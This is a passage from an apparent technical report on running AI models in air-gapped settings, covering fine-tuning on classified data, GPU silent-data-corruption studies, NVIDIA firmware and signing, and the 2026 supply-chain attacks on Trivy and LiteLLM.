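| Serving | Finished weights, serving software, security fixes, hardware repairs and an occasional new model | Yes, from 2024 |
| Fine-tuning | All of the above, plus training software that fits the model and usually the developer's advice | Plans and general claims, but no documented case for a commercial frontier model |
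| Development | All of the above, plus frequent framework releases, large public datasets, new generations of chips and close vendor support | No known frontier model |

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than serving. Serving takes two bytes per parameter, while a common training method takes about 16 because it also stores the parameter's gradient, a more precise copy of its value and two running averages. Not counting the intermediate results of each step, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 1,120 GB, compared with 140 GB for serving.

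Engineers can avoid most of this by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and freezing the original ones. They replace a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together contain 262,144, or about 0.4 per cent as many. But an adapter is made for one model, so staff have to train and test it again when a newer model arrives. Fine-tuning can therefore add to the version lag.

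Retrieval is another way to use classified information. A search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the analyst's question, and the model answers from that text without changing its weights. The search program can also check which documents the analyst is allowed to see. Access is harder to control with a fine-tuned model, because it may repeat secrets from its training data to anyone who can use it.

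beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces the opening of a 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, which raised this risk. The report said that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to a summary by The Decoder, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need clearances to see any of it. Officials planned to test the models on unclassified data first. Until then, The Decoder says, commercial models had been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it.

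Two other accounts suggest that some training has already taken place. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, the Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole writes that fine-tuning is "happening quietly" in air-gapped government laboratories. In the process he describes, a model is trained first on unclassified military text and then on classified documents, after which cleared analysts correct and rank its answers. He names no system and reports no results. Vox reports that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests is now used to train AI at Los Alamos. It doesn't identify the model, and the laboratory may have trained its own smaller scientific models instead of changing o3.

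If the Pentagon goes ahead with fine-tuning, it will probably need more help from the developers than it does now. Companies keep their training methods secret, and a customer who received only the weights would have to find suitable training settings by trial and error. The fine-tuned weights might be classified, since they could contain secrets. In that case, only the developer's cleared staff could examine a model that had started to give bad answers.

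### Anthropic and dependence on one supplier

In early 2026, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models it was already using in classified settings. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government considered designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work, and Anthropic said it would challenge any such designation in court. OpenAI, which took on classified work that Anthropic would not accept on the Pentagon's terms, also opposed the label.

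The department argues that it should control its own operations. It said it would deploy the models covered by the May agreements for "lawful operational use", DW reported. On this view, the law should determine what the armed forces may do with a tool, and suppliers should not add their own limits once commanders rely on it. Anthropic argues that a developer may refuse to support uses it considers unacceptable, and that the government should not punish it for refusing. A company that expected such punishment might also hesitate to offer its best models for classified work.

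Replacing a model already in use takes time. The US military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using it, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Los Alamos computing director Gary Grider told Vox that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent" on o3. Users build prompts, programs and habits around one model, and its replacement may respond differently.

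If a government holds a model's weights on its own air-gapped machine, the developer can't switch the model off over the internet, and it will keep working even if a dispute of this kind ends the relationship. The government would lose new versions, repairs and advice, and that loss would matter more each month. The effect could be much quicker in a cloud where the developer's staff run the safety filters.

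With eight suppliers, the department is less exposed to a dispute with any one of them. Models from Reflection, which DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, could reduce that exposure further, because a customer with its own copy of an open model can run and modify it without the developer. But having several suppliers only helps if the department keeps more than one model accredited and tested on the same tasks. Otherwise it still has to do that work after a dispute begins. The department's agreement with OpenAI leaves the safety stack under OpenAI's control, so changing supplier has not removed its dependence on a vendor.

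A contract could require a supplier to provide security fixes for perhaps a year after either side ends the agreement. That would give the government time to replace the supplier's software, although officials who had just declared the supplier a security risk might be reluctant to install the fixes.

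## The Llama 3 training run: finding faulty hardware in a large GPU cluster

When a GPU that serves a finished model fails, the operator can send its requests to another one. During training, however, thousands of GPUs work on a single calculation and usually have to stop together when one fails. Meta's 2024 record of training Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, shows how often this happens. A few of the failures produced wrong numbers without any error message. Engineers find these the hardest to trace, so an isolated laboratory might miss its chip maker's help most when they occur.

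### How often a large cluster stops

Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and reported on 54 days of training. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption (SDC), in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result and reports no error. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, put SDC's share of the unexpected interruptions at 1.4 per cent. Together, the two figures give an estimate of the total:

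- unexpected interruptions ≈ 6 / 0.014 ≈ 430
- mean time between them ≈ (54 × 24 hours) / 430 ≈ 3.0 hours

Because 1.4 per cent is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 414 to 444 stops, or one every 2.9 to 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives one every 2.78 hours, or about 466 in 54 days, but that count may include planned stops.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 6.1 times as many GPUs as Meta used. If each GPU, along with its share of the servers and network, fails independently and at the same rate as in Meta's run, the larger cluster would stop about every 30 minutes.

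A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.9, so Meta seems to have cut it by around 40 per cent. At the new rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, but the paper gives an interval of only 18 minutes at that scale. Larger jobs may fail more often per GPU, or the two figures may count different events.

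The interval between failures matters because restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves only 44 per cent of the time for training, compared with 80 per cent if failures are 50 minutes apart. Meta divided the GPUs into groups that each held a full copy of the model, so that when a GPU failed, only its group restarted and the others kept training. This reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful training time to 80 per cent, even with a failure every 18 minutes. Meta did this in software, so an isolated laboratory with good enough engineers could do the same.

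The job on 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Numerical errors and SDC | 37 | 5.5% |
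| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Everything else | 97 | 14.3% |

Meta's automatic tools dealt with many of these problems by removing or restarting the faulty server. Some drives had a firmware bug that made them read-only. Meta could remove those servers itself, but normally only the drive's maker can fix the firmware.

The 37 numerical interruptions took much more work. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation lasted several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous, and engineers worked out which server held them. This category also includes numerical errors other than SDC, so its 5.5 per cent share doesn't show that SDC has become more common since Llama 3.

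### Why error checks miss the fault

A GPU can start producing wrong results long after it passes its first tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40 per cent after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggested that repeated heavy computation had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

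GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes, extra bits that reveal when a stored value has changed. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that these codes can't detect mistakes in arithmetic. If the GPU multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong answer without reporting an error. Zheng and colleagues found that the defective GPUs' error counts, clock speeds and temperatures gave no warning.

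Training programs often check for NaN ("not a number") and infinity, which can result from a badly wrong calculation. Tung and colleagues tested how much these checks miss by simulating permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Only 1.01 per cent of the 600 million corrupted values were NaN or infinity. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. One fault can corrupt many values, so the checks may catch more than 1 per cent of faults. The study was done at NVIDIA and needed a detailed circuit design that customers don't have.

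Faults are also intermittent. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was defective, and only one run gave a different result. Other faults appear only with particular operations or ranges of numbers, so a GPU can pass a general test and still fail in training.

### What wrong numbers do to a model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of SDC. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data and order of operations. Healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

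They ran the comparison in three ways. In the first, they replaced the faulty server's output with the correct values after each part of a layer, so that errors couldn't build up. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this test, while the worst got wrong 2.9 per cent of the values in one part of the calculation. In the second, they corrected the model's weights only after each training step. The gradient, which determines how a step changes the weights, was never off by more than 5.1 per cent of its size.

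In the third, they let the errors accumulate. The models' weights drifted away from those on the healthy servers, although the loss (the prediction error that engineers watch during training) stayed nearly identical. Most models fine-tuned on faulty servers performed about as well as the model from a healthy server, and the differences were no larger than those from shuffling the data differently. But on one faulty server the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored zero on a question-answering test where the healthy server's model scored 91 per cent.

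A typical fault may therefore be harmless, but engineers can't rely on that. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study on faulty hardware, found that the harm correlated strongly with how stable the training was. Ma and colleagues used small models on single servers. A large cluster averages one server's errors with correct results from many others, but the errors then reach every copy of the model.

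Later studies deliberately inserted errors to see which ones matter. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits during matrix multiplication while training models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In their first test, only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its magnitude, had a measurable effect. Errors did the most damage in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

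*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in different parts of the model. In the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, the most lasting damage came from errors in the values that attention uses to decide which words are relevant to one another. These errors barely changed the loss at first, so an engineer watching for sudden jumps would probably miss them. Both studies used far more errors than a real cluster would produce, so they are little guide to how often such damage happens.

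### Checking the arithmetic as it runs

Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that looks for wrong results during training, and ran it at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. One of its methods is a checksum for matrix multiplication. If C = AB, and **1** is a column of ones, then:

C**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side sums each row of the result, C. The right side computes the same totals without using C, and takes far less computation than the original multiplication. If the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation to confirm the error.

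The main difficulty is that models train largely on 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors can hide a real fault. AEGIS therefore calculates the totals from the more precise 32-bit values that the GPU holds before it rounds the result. In tests with inserted errors, the errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for 16-bit checksums to detect them as reliably as 32-bit ones. This may help explain why Ma and colleagues couldn't make checksums work on their faulty servers, although Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that those faults lay outside the matrix multiplication units.

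AEGIS also checks calculations that the training program already repeats. To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The two versions should match exactly, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents AEGIS detected.

Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. If Meta's GPUs behaved similarly, the Llama 3 run probably had silent errors beyond the six that interrupted training. Other checks at ByteDance found one fault in an operation that AEGIS didn't cover, and there may have been others that nobody found.

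The 18 incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs, or one faulty GPU for every 2.7 million GPU-hours. At that rate, engineers running a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would find a faulty one about every 27 hours, or 325 a year. The rate would probably fall as they removed the worst ones, since 13 of the 18 incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment.

### From a strange result to a returned part

ByteDance's second system, SDCHunter, finds the GPU responsible once engineers suspect a fault. With it, a typical investigation goes through six steps:

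1. **Detect.** An automatic check reports an error, or engineers notice an unexplained crash or a jump in the loss. The error message may mislead them. In one case, a corrupted calculation caused a crash later in the program, at a line of code that was correct.
2. **Reproduce.** Engineers return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeat the same steps on the same data. The program must perform its operations in a fixed order, or ordinary rounding differences will look like faults. ByteDance trains this way all the time and measured a slowdown of less than 0.01 per cent.
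3. **Isolate the machine.** SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of their results. Engineers remove the group of machines that disagrees, and training resumes within an hour. They then compare that group with a healthy one, layer by layer, until they find the first wrong value and the GPU that produced it.
4. **Run vendor tests.** If the GPU fails the manufacturer's diagnostic programs, it goes for repair. If it passes, engineers keep repeating the calculation that exposed the fault.
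5. **Replace the part.** A technician installs a spare and tests the server before it rejoins the cluster.
6. **Return it for analysis.** The manufacturer looks for the physical cause, which may affect other GPUs of the same design.

An air gap has little effect on the first three steps and much more on the last three:

| Step | What the laboratory needs from the vendor | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
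| Detect | Nothing, once it has written its own checks | Small |
| Reproduce | Nothing | Small, because the data and checkpoint stay inside |
| Isolate the machine | Nothing | Small, if there are spare machines for comparison |
| Run vendor tests | Closed diagnostic programs, improved with data from many customers | New versions arrive late, and the vendor doesn't see the results |
| Replace the part | A working part | None until the local stock runs out |
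| Return for analysis | Examination of the failed part, ideally with the calculation that exposed the fault | The part may have to stay, and the original calculation certainly does |

Even if security staff check what a GPU's firmware chip retains and approve the GPU's return, the manufacturer may find nothing wrong. Lei and colleagues restarted a GPU that had a known memory fault, and it immediately passed every offline test. The fault reappeared a month later. A GPU shipped to the factory also loses power, so it could pass the factory's tests for the same reason.

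The manufacturer would have a better chance if it had the calculation that triggered the fault. The laboratory can't send its training data, but it may be able to write a harmless test program, as Livermore's programmers could for a compiler bug. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single matrix unit that failed on a particular instruction. They also varied the inputs to a faulty multiplication and found that errors occurred only within certain ranges. A laboratory could write a short program that multiplies invented numbers in the same range, check the file for secrets, and send it.

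Data from other customers is harder to replace. A manufacturer that receives failed parts from many clusters can notice that one production batch or firmware version is causing failures. According to @Scale's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, NVIDIA is studying silent errors from its chips to its customers' data centres. An isolated laboratory can still import the resulting advice and tests, so it loses less from its isolation than others lose from not having its data.

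The loss also depends on the laboratory's size. At AEGIS's rate, a laboratory with 100,000 GPUs would find more faulty ones in two months than Zheng and colleagues had for their study, enough to start looking for patterns. A laboratory with 5,000 GPUs would find about 16 a year and depend much more on the manufacturer's knowledge.

### Substitutes for the vendor's help

The surest way to detect an error is to run every calculation on two GPUs and compare the results. That doubles the computing, and identifying the right answer requires a third copy. Ma and colleagues suggest instead adding one group of GPUs that repeats the work of a different group at each step. In a cluster with 64 groups, this adds about 1.6 per cent to the computing but checks each group only once every 64 steps. If a fault affects one step in 100 and a step takes 20 seconds, the check would take about 36 hours on average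 to catch it.

Other substitutes have been measured, though mostly by the people who built them:

| Method | Extra computing | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 0.86% in production; up to 2.6% with fuller checks | 18 incidents, with one known miss | Doesn't cover every operation |
| SDCHunter | Less than 4% during replay | All confirmed faulty GPUs; 91% of inserted errors | Starts only after something looks wrong |
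| TrainSDC | 1.65–6.76% | Kept training close to normal on two models of about a billion parameters or less | Tested only with inserted, temporary errors |
| Vendor's diagnostic tests | Hours of idle time for each GPU | 2 of 8 faulty machines at ByteDance; 30% in another comparison | Miss faults that need particular data |
| GPU-Burn, a public stress test | Idle time during the test | 20% | Runs generic calculations |

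Vendor tests would probably catch a larger share of faulty GPUs in a new cluster than they did at ByteDance, which had already removed the GPUs with obvious faults. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the tests catch about 70 per cent. Even at that rate, three in ten faulty GPUs would stay in service, so an isolated laboratory with the vendor's latest tests would still have to build its own tests.

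Local tests work best when they resemble the laboratory's real work. Zheng and colleagues found ten of their 23 defective GPUs by running production workloads on idle machines. The cloud provider that supplied Ma and colleagues' servers runs a short training job and compares the result with a known correct answer. An isolated laboratory could do the same, but a new version of PyTorch or cuBLAS may change the rounding, so staff would have to recalculate the reference answers on healthy machines after each software import.

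Recomputation can also repair the damage. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated the latest training step when they found a suspicious change to the weights. This works for a brief error, but all the faults that AEGIS detected came from lasting defects, and some GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study failed on every replay. A laboratory should therefore repeat a suspicious step on a different GPU.

That requires spare machines, which also speed up ordinary recovery. Salpekar and colleagues found that finding replacement GPUs could take up to five minutes after a failure, and that keeping a few on standby removed most of the wait. The number of spares needed depends mainly on how long repairs take. In Meta's newer data, 78 per cent of interruptions were related to hardware. For 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, that is about 22 hardware interruptions a day. If each one disabled a server for three days,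 67 servers would be unavailable at any time. If repairs took two weeks because the supplier's engineers needed escorts or a part was out of stock, 314 would be unavailable, or 2.5 per cent of the cluster.

These estimates are high, because a restart fixes some of the faults. But they suggest that the 1 per cent of spare nodes Los Alamos requires for its next flagship machine would be enough for an AI cluster of this size only if the average repair took less than six days.

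## NVIDIA's drivers and firmware: code the customer cannot read or repair

Spare machines let an isolated laboratory keep training when a GPU breaks, but they don't help with a bug in NVIDIA's firmware, because they run the same firmware. The laboratory has to avoid whatever triggers the bug until NVIDIA publishes a fix and staff can import it. NVIDIA has published the source of part of its driver since 2022, so customers can make some repairs, but much of the code that controls a GPU is still closed.

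### Which parts are open

NVIDIA's Linux driver has two main parts. The kernel modules run inside the operating system's core, where a flaw can expose the whole machine. The user-space driver is a set of libraries that other programs call. One of these libraries, libcuda, connects CUDA programs to the GPU.

NVIDIA published an open version of the kernel modules in 2022. Armstrong (2024) announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that the company would move to it fully. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell and later chips work only with the open modules. The user-space driver stayed closed, as TechSpot noted at the time.

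The open modules don't contain all the code that controls the GPU. They rely on firmware that runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU. In *Open Source?* (2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 explains that NVIDIA moved low-level control code out of the kernel module and into that closed firmware. The commenter is anonymous, but NVIDIA also states that the open modules can't support older chips that lack a GSP.

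| Part | Is the source public? | Can a customer install its own fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Yes | Yes |
| User-space driver | No | Only by altering compiled code, which NVIDIA's licence restricts |
| GSP firmware | No | No |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | No | No, but it can write replacements for single routines |
| Container toolkit | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware on network cards and management controllers | Mostly not | Usually not |

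### What the open kernel modules changed

A laboratory can now inspect the NVIDIA code that has the most control over its servers, and can repair some flaws without waiting for a complete driver. *2025 Bulletins*, an unofficial collection, reproduces part of NVIDIA's October 2025 driver bulletin, which lists a flaw in a Linux kernel module that an attacker might use to crash the module. Engineers could compare the source of the fixed release with their own, copy the correction and rebuild the module. Reviewers would need to read only the few changed lines.

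Customers can't install a new kernel module by itself, because it won't work with older user-space libraries. NVIDIA warned in 2022 that every part of the driver must come from the same release. The GSP firmware also carries the driver's version number, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*.

The published code has also helped outside developers, including the volunteers and Linux companies that write Nouveau, an alternative driver. *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver*, in the Linux kernel documentation, cites NVIDIA's source for the format of messages to the GSP. But Nouveau still needs NVIDIA's firmware on recent chips, and it doesn't run CUDA, so a laboratory that trains models can't use it in place of NVIDIA's driver.

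The move to open modules also removed a workaround. On some older chips, an operator who suspects a bug in the GSP firmware can switch it off with a driver setting and let the closed kernel module do its work instead. That isn't possible on Blackwell, which requires the open modules, which in turn require the GSP.

### How signed firmware prevents repair

Before NVIDIA releases firmware, it signs the file's checksum with a private key. When the driver loads the firmware, the GPU checks the signature against a public key built into the hardware. If anyone has changed even one instruction, the check fails and the firmware doesn't run.

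This check is valuable to an isolated laboratory because it prevents attackers from replacing the GPU's firmware with a version that copies model weights, even if they have full control of a server or intercept the hardware on its way to the site. Malicious firmware would be hard to detect by other means because it runs beneath the operating system and its security tools.

The same check stops the laboratory from installing its own repair. Its engineers might find a firmware bug that freezes the GPU during a particular memory operation and identify the faulty instruction. But they can't sign a corrected file, so they would have to avoid the operation, return to an older driver or wait for NVIDIA to fix it. The laboratory can sign its own Linux kernel modules, because it controls its servers and can add its signing key to the list of keys those servers accept.

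Starting with some of the Maxwell chips of 2014, only firmware signed by NVIDIA could raise the GPU's clock speed. Nouveau's developers had the skill to write a driver but could not get past the signature check, and NVIDIA did not give them suitable firmware. As a result, Nouveau left many of these GPUs running at their slow starting speed for years.

Signing also concentrates trust in one company. If someone stole NVIDIA's firmware signing key, or a government forced the company to misuse it, customers' GPUs would accept malicious firmware as genuine. In 2022, hackers stole two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to sign malware. Those certificates could not sign GPU firmware, but the theft shows that a large chip maker can lose signing keys.

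### How many flaws NVIDIA has fixed

NVIDIA announces security fixes in bulletins that list each flaw by its CVE number. The minimum counts below combine NVIDIA's own list for the first half of 2025 with later records. The sources include *2025 Bulletins*, the vulnerability database GCVE, the bulletin list at Vulners, and notices from the South Korean security company AhnLab, such as its *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026).

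| Component | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | At least 20 | At least 18 |
| Container toolkit | At least 6 | None listed by the end of May |
| Firmware on GPU boards and network cards | At least 3 | At least 2 |

The true totals are probably higher, especially for 2026, but the driver figures include flaws in NVIDIA's Windows and virtual-GPU software, which many training clusters don't use.

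Across all NVIDIA products, stack.watch counted 174 flaws in 2025 and 418 in 2026 up to 20 November. The rise is weak evidence about the closed code, because many of the latest entries concern open-source tools such as Megatron-LM, a library for training large models, and Slurm, the job scheduler that NVIDIA now maintains. One Slurm flaw published in November let users reach machines outside their assigned job, and a laboratory could correct it in the source code.

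NVIDIA issued six of the driver bulletins between January 2025 and May 2026, an average of 96 days apart. A laboratory could therefore plan about four routine driver imports a year, each soon after a bulletin. It couldn't set the dates far in advance, because the gaps between bulletins ranged from 77 to 111 days.

Since October 2026, NVIDIA has published bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats. These should make it easier to automate the regular imports of vulnerability data that Sonatype recommends.

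### Two fixes and what isolated sites had to import

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives a program inside a container access to the GPU. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let a malicious container image run code with high privileges on the host machine. On a shared server, an attacker could use the flaw to read other users' data or copy the weights of a model in training.

An air gap doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because staff may import the malicious image themselves or an insider may build one. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, so an isolated site had to import version 1.17.8 or later. If the site used NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs NVIDIA's software across a Kubernetes cluster, it also had to update the Operator. It did not need new firmware, and because the toolkit is open source, its engineers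 could have patched their own copy.

The driver fixes of 19 May 2026 were harder to assess because reports disagreed on the number and severity of the flaws. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counted 14, most of them rated high-severity. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10 and could give an attacker greater control of the machine. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counted 15 and rated them all low. It also noted that an attacker needs local access. Employees and AI agents on an isolated cluster already have that access.

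In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone who looked after GPU servers on a financial company's air-gapped network asked whether an isolated site had to install the bulletin's fix at all, and which version each machine needed. The writer had no NVIDIA support contract, and Dell, which made the servers, had said to ask NVIDIA.

The post lists what appear to be 11 servers with five different driver versions. Public records answer part of the question:

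- Three servers ran version 580.173.02. MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, gives 580.159.03 as the first safe version in that branch for another flaw in the same bulletin, so these three probably needed nothing.
- Three ran 580.65.06, which is too old.
- Four ran drivers from the 535 branch. The research-computing group OSG lists that branch as affected in *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), and these servers probably needed a newer 535 release.
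- One ran 575.57.08. OSG lists only the 595, 580 and 535 branches, so staff probably had to move this server to a different branch.

With a support contract, the writer could have asked privately. Instead, anyone who read the forum post could see which driver versions the site was running.

### Licences, support periods and attestation

A laboratory that runs CUDA directly on its own servers doesn't need a licence server, but one that uses NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines does. For isolated networks, NVIDIA offers the Delegated License Service, which the customer runs locally. An administrator registers it by uploading a small file to NVIDIA's licensing website from outside the network, then brings back a file containing the licences. The licence server also needs security updates, which NVIDIA issued in November 2024 and February 2026.

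NVIDIA generally supports a production branch of its data-centre driver for one year and a long-term branch for three. The 535 branch, which dates from 2023, was still receiving security fixes in May 2026. Network firmware also has long-term branches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists September 2025 fixes for BlueField, a programmable network card, in the current firmware and in the long-term branches of 2022, 2023 and 2024.

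With a long-term branch, staff can import fixes without taking on new features. That suits a site that serves finished models better than one that develops them.

The difference between open and closed code matters more once support ends. In January 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in runx, a small open-source tool for managing experiments, but said it would not release a patch because support had ended. Anyone still using runx can repair it themselves. The owner of a GPU with a similar flaw in unsupported firmware can only accept the risk, reduce access to the machine or replace the hardware. Sometimes a fix depends on a personal contact. For two flaws from October 2024, AhnLab's *NVIDIA Family Security Update Advisory* told owners of the first BlueField cards to ask their NVIDIA programme manager.

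Attestation lets a GPU prove what firmware it is running. The GPU produces a signed report, and a separate program compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. The program also checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the chip's certificate. Both checks normally use NVIDIA's online services. An isolated laboratory can run the comparison locally, but it has to import the reference values for every driver and firmware version it uses. If staff installed an update without importing its reference values, healthy GPUs would fail the check. The laboratory would also learn of a revoked certificate only at its next import.

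NVIDIA publishes instructions for installing the GPU Operator without internet access. The customer copies the container images to a local registry and sets up a local mirror of operating-system packages. The Operator needs the mirror because it usually compiles the kernel modules on the server, using files that match the server's exact version of Linux. A routine Linux update can therefore stop the GPUs from working if staff forget to import the matching files.

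### AMD's more open software

AMD publishes much more of its software than NVIDIA does.

| Part | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Open, distributed separately from Linux | Open, included in Linux |
| Library that connects programs to the GPU | Closed | Open |
| Main library for multiplying matrices | cuBLAS, closed | rocBLAS, open |
| GPU firmware | Closed and signed | Mostly closed and signed |

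If a matrix multiplication on an AMD chip gives the wrong answer, an isolated laboratory with capable engineers can trace the calculation through the open-source framework, library and driver, and correct the fault in any of them. On an NVIDIA chip, the laboratory could trace it only as far as cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source matrix library.

AMD's customers still can't repair the firmware. In 2024, tiny corp, a start-up that builds AI computers, complained publicly that bugs in AMD's firmware were crashing its machines and asked AMD to publish the source. Tiny corp could modify the software above the firmware but had to wait for AMD to fix the bugs.

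Open code also doesn't replace the people who wrote it. A chip maker's engineers know how the hardware is meant to behave, including details that aren't in any public document. Lawrence Livermore maintains much of El Capitan's software itself, but it still relied on AMD's engineers to prepare the machine.

AI models may reduce this need for outside expertise, because a laboratory could use its own to read millions of lines of driver code and suggest repairs. Models can also analyse compiled code, so closed libraries may become easier to understand. But the laboratory still couldn't sign a corrected version of the firmware, even if it understood the firmware perfectly.

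### Inspection and source escrow

Governments and large customers sometimes negotiate inspection agreements that let them read closed source code but not change it. Microsoft has offered governments this kind of access to Windows since 2003. A laboratory with similar access to GPU firmware could look for hidden functions and diagnose faults, but it would still need NVIDIA to release a fix.

Under source escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases the code to the customer if the supplier closes or stops providing support. For signed firmware, the deposit would also have to include the build tools and some way to sign the result. NVIDIA would have good reason to withhold its own signing key, because anyone who obtained it could sign firmware for other customers' GPUs.

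A chip could instead accept a second key that belongs to one customer and works only on that customer's hardware. The laboratory could then install an emergency repair, but an insider who stole the key could install malicious firmware. Requiring several people to approve each signature would reduce that risk. NVIDIA would have to design the feature into the chip, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop. A laboratory would therefore have to negotiate for a second key several chip generations before needing it.

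## The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning: what an air gap would have stopped

An isolated laboratory can read and repair open-source software, but first it has to import a clean copy. In 2026, attackers repeatedly took over the accounts or build systems behind popular AI packages and published malicious versions under the real names. Comparing checksums would not have revealed the malicious versions, because PyPI calculates its public checksum from whatever file it receives. Most of the attackers wanted passwords and keys, which an air gap would have stopped from leaving the laboratory, but an air gap does much less against an attacker who wants to cause damage.

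### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner that searches software for known flaws, and many projects run it every time they build a new version. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a configuration mistake in late February to steal one of the project's access tokens. The maintainers replaced their credentials but missed some, so the attackers still had access.

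On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy (0.69.4). They also altered 76 of the 77 published versions of an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, where many projects build their software. The malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) says the exposure lasted about three hours for the program and about 12 hours for the add-on.

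One project that used Trivy was LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use models from many companies through a single interface. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that its build system installed Trivy without specifying a version and stored the credentials for publishing LiteLLM where the scanner could read them. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. These looked for much the same things as the malicious Trivy had.

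Accounts of how long the exposure lasted range from 40 minutes, in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), to three hours, in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until PyPI blocked further downloads. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI received the upload and imposed the block. PyPI also received its first user report 79 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have been over. People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

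Three days later, the attackers did the same to telnyx, a package for a communications service. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the LiteLLM attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

### From xinference to a second LiteLLM attack

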